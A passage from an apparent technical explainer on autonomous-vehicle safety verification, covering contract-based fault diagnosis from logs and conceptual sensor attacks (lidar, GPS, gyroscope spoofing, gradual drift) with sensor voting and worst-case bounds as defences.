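log:          a = 2, b = 7, o = 3
```

The system guarantee follows from a ≤ 2 and o ≤ a. In the log, a ≤ 2 holds but o ≤ a does not. Component 2 has failed, because b is 7 and its contract requires b ≤ 3 when its assumptions hold, as they do here. Component 3 guarantees o ≤ a only when its own assumption holds, and b = 7 makes that assumption false, so component 3 has not violated its contract.

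Component 3's output exceeds a, so it may be faulty too, but its contract allows any output when b is above 5. Engineers would have to repair component 2 and test again to find out whether component 3 is faulty.

In the example based on the Alice van, the search checked only 50 of 656 conditions. The fraction was this small partly because Graebener and colleagues had added 100 unrelated guarantees to each component to test whether the search would skip them. The method can't find a fault that has no effect on the system's guarantees, or two faults that cancel out. It is sure to find the cause of a failure only if the log is complete, and for perception a complete log includes the true state. Testers can record the true state on a test track, but after an accident on a public road investigators would have to reconstruct it.

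### Deliberate attacks on sensors

Tests measure how often errors occur by chance, but an attacker can cause them deliberately. Suppose one image in 10,000 makes the estimator overstate the gap by ten metres. Ordinary driving rarely produces that image, but someone who has found it could display it on every approach. A measured conformance rate, a conformal bound or a calibrated confidence gives no protection against this, because all three depend on new situations resembling the old ones.

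Researchers have altered a vehicle's distance measurements by shining a laser into its lidar, steered a yacht off course with false GPS signals and crashed a quadcopter by disturbing its gyroscope (cited in Xiang, Fulton and Chong, *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2021).

One model of a braking car has separate variables for the real speed and the measured speed. The controller normally receives the real speed, but an attack on the sensor can replace it with any value. Robust safety means that an attack on a given set of sensors can't make a safe system unsafe. The car isn't robustly safe if its only speed sensor is attacked, because a false reading of zero would let it keep accelerating towards the obstacle. It is robustly safe if it has three speed sensors with a vote between them and the attacker controls only one.

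Their sensors are exact unless attacked, but taking the middle reading also works with ordinary errors, as it did for the brake with three distance sensors. If two of the three speed sensors are accurate to within 0.5 metres per second, the middle reading is too, however far an attack shifts the third. The brake's proof already covers an error of that size. The method fails if one attack can reach two sensors, for example because they share a weakness.

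Without a safeguard such as a vote, an attacker can gradually push the error past its bound. If the error in the gap grows by 0.1 metres per reading, it exceeds 1.5 metres after 16 readings, or 1.6 seconds, and no single jump is large enough to look suspicious.

A worst-case bound is still useful against an attack that stays within it. The brake's proof covers every sequence of errors within the bounds, including one chosen by an attacker who knows exactly how the controller works. The sensor tolerances derived in differential dynamic logic cover such attacks too. A bound that holds for 99 per cent of runs doesn't cover them, because the attacker can choose errors that produce the other 1 per cent.

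The contract doesn't limit how far the gap can be underestimated. An attacker who stays within the brake's bounds could therefore make the car detect a lorry when the motorway ahead is empty, and so stop in front of the traffic behind it, without breaking any of the three contracts.
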